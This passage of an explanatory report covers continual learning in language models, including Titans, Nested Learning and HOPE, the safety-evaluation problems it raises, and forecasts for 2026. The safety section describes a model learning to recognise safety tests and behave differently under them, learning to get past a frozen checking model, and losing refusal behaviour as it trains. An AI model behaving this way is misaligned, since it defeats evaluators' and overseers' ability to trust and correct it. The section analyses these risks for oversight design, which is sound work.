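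Lampinen sees the main gap as cumulative learning, in which each thing a system learns makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns a new one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest. They can often learn a task well in context, but researchers have no general method for making them use what they learned in later tasks.

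Lampinen sees two ways forward. Combining notes, retrieval and training on what the model learned in context may be enough, though cost is the main obstacle. Or developers may have to remove the artificial boundary between what a model learns in context and what it learns in its weights. Brains have no such boundary, since connections between neurons change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. Still, continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, because current language models have already produced new insights without learning new fields the way a mathematician does.

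The firm can also use its test for loss of plasticity to check whether its agent learns cumulatively, by seeing whether later versions need fewer examples to learn the same unfamiliar skill.

### Models with fast and slow parts

Some designs change part of a model's weights during use, an approach called test-time training. In a simple version, a system trains on a few examples of a problem just before attempting it, as SEAL did with its grid puzzles. Other designs build the learning into the model. One part of the network serves as a memory $M$, and its weights change as the model processes text. For each piece of text, the model produces a key $k$, which works like a label, and a value $v$, the content to store. The memory learns to return the value when it gets the key:

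$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\,\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2.$$

Unexpected text causes a large error and therefore a large change to the memory, while predictable text changes almost nothing. Suppose the memory is a single number that should be 1 and is currently 0.2. With a step size of 0.25, each update halves the error, so the number moves to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9.

Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, uses this kind of memory. Transformer describes it as a small module that updates its own weights in real time when something surprising happens, alongside a larger core model that stays frozen. In many such designs, the memory returns to its saved starting weights when a new text begins, so the model learns during a task but keeps nothing afterwards, much as it loses its context. If Google kept the changed memory and used it for every customer, it would have to deal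 with forgetting and privacy again.

Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, extends the idea from two speeds to several. Fast layers update immediately on new information, and slow layers stay stable to prevent forgetting. To see why both are useful, suppose each new lesson moves a fast part 50% of the way towards what it teaches and a slow part 1% of the way. The table shows how much of one lesson each part holds.

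| | Fast part | Slow part |
|---|---|---|
| After one occurrence | 50% | 1% |
| After ten unrelated lessons | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| After 100 occurrences | nearly 100% | 63% |
| After 100 occurrences and ten unrelated lessons | 0.1% | 57% |

The fast part helps with today's project, while the slow part keeps what recurs. The firm already has a rough version of this, with contexts that change at every step, notes that change daily and weights that change weekly. Nested Learning puts parts that change at different speeds inside one network.

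The researchers tested it with a model called HOPE, which beat standard language models on several benchmarks. HOPE had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the trillion that outsiders estimated for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. HOPE showed better memory in the tests, but the researchers didn't check whether it could learn new skills in real use. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the method was enough for full continual learning. Liu thought it probably only made the model forget a little less. He also warned that when several parts learn at once, developers can't easily tell which part caused a mistake.

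*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. The HOPE results are too small in scale to settle this on their own, but they show that a model can be somewhere between completely frozen and completely changeable.

### What happens to a safety evaluation

When a government institute evaluates a model, it tests a copy supplied by the developer and writes a report. The report applies to the released model because the tested copy has the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continuous learning breaks this connection. With separate updates, the model stays fixed between updates, so the results hold until the next one. A model that learns continuously may have changed by the time people use it.

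The change can happen without an attack. A coding assistant could become better at breaking into systems by learning from conversations with legitimate security researchers. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it meets them. After an accident, investigators might be unable to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both were responsible. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that learn after release. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) says that many alignment methods assume a single base model that doesn't change.

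A safety test result could soon be out of date. Liu, Fu and Ho found that the refusal rates of models that trained on their own data fell by 15 to 20 points within 200 training steps. If the firm's agent took one step for every 100 tasks, it would take 200 steps in two days, and most of the drop could happen before a weekly safety test.

Separate updates lose much of their advantage when they come too close together. To catch a one-point loss 80% of the time, the firm needs about 12,600 tasks for a typical pair of models, which take about 30 hours to collect. With a five-hour cycle, six more versions would be ready before the firm had enough new tasks to test the first. Shortening the cycle therefore brings the firm closer to continuous learning in risk as well as speed. Separate updates still differ in that the firm can always pause releases until testing catches up, and it will have an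 exact copy of whichever version its users have.

The Initiative suggests several remedies, none of them fully developed.

**Limits on drift.** The developer would measure how far the model had moved from the version that evaluators tested, and a large enough distance would trigger a new evaluation. Choosing the measure is hard. In the same experiments, one model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9%. If we count only whether the model refuses or complies, the KL divergence from old to new is about 0.31 nats on those requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and nothing else changes, the average over all requests is only 0.0003 nats. A limit on average drift could easily miss the loss of a safety behaviour, so the developer would need separate limits for rare and dangerous situations.

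Logs of what the model learned would help investigators after an accident, but investigators couldn't tell from them what each training example did to the weights. Saved copies of the model would help more. If the developer kept one copy a day for a year, investigators could find the day a lasting fault first appeared with about nine tests, halving the remaining period each time.

**Separating stable and changeable parts** would keep safety behaviours in a part of the model that deployment can't alter. But a model's answers depend on all its active parts, so an adapter can change the model's behaviour even if every original weight stays fixed. Liu, Fu and Ho partly apply this remedy by penalising changes to the features behind refusals. A frozen checking model outside the agent wouldn't drift, but the agent could learn to get past it if the agent's rewards depended on the checker's approval.

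Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor the model throughout its use instead of approving it once. They would need permanent access to its weights and training data. The Initiative also warns that a continuous learner learns from the tests, and may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off and then deleting the copy, but the result would describe the model only at the moment of copying.

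The Initiative also proposes monitoring the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of sampling from an endless range of possible requests. They might also detect damage before it affected the model's answers. However, existing methods mostly describe a fixed network, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature as the weights around it change. A model could also develop harmful behaviour through features that nobody was monitoring.

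For now, the firm has little reason to give up fixed versions. Notes already remove most of the delay for simple lessons, and the firm's weekly tests would be much harder to replace.

### Forecasts for 2026

In mid-2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem for language models. He gave 2032 as his median estimate for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

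By early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have announced a general solution to continual learning. Early in the year, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might need one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning and better memory. In April he still listed continual learning among the missing abilities. In October he shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes his greater confidence partly to progress with autonomous agents. The article also names continual learning as a remaining obstacle, but bases this on his April remarks.

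Researchers at other companies also treated the problem as open that autumn. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them what technical failure might prevent a world full of superintelligent systems by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, described a scenario in which models generalize poorly and continual learning remains unsolved, though he thought it unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed and added that models might still show poor judgement or fail to check their own work.

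Other leaders thought AGI had already arrived. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release of GPT-6 Astra the start of "the AGI era" and said he personally considered the goal reached. As AGI Society notes, he gave no specific definition or test, so his statement doesn't show whether he considered continual learning solved or unnecessary.

Douglas didn't define "satisfying" either. If it means a leading public model whose weights change safely with each experience, his prediction was almost certainly too early. The prediction looks more accurate if frequent retraining and useful memory count, because agents now have both. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills files and context would be the main solution and that this would be clear within the year. In a small survey of AI safety researchers, five of seven put the chance of widespread continually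 learning agents within three years below 50%, but their estimates spanned 70 percentage points.
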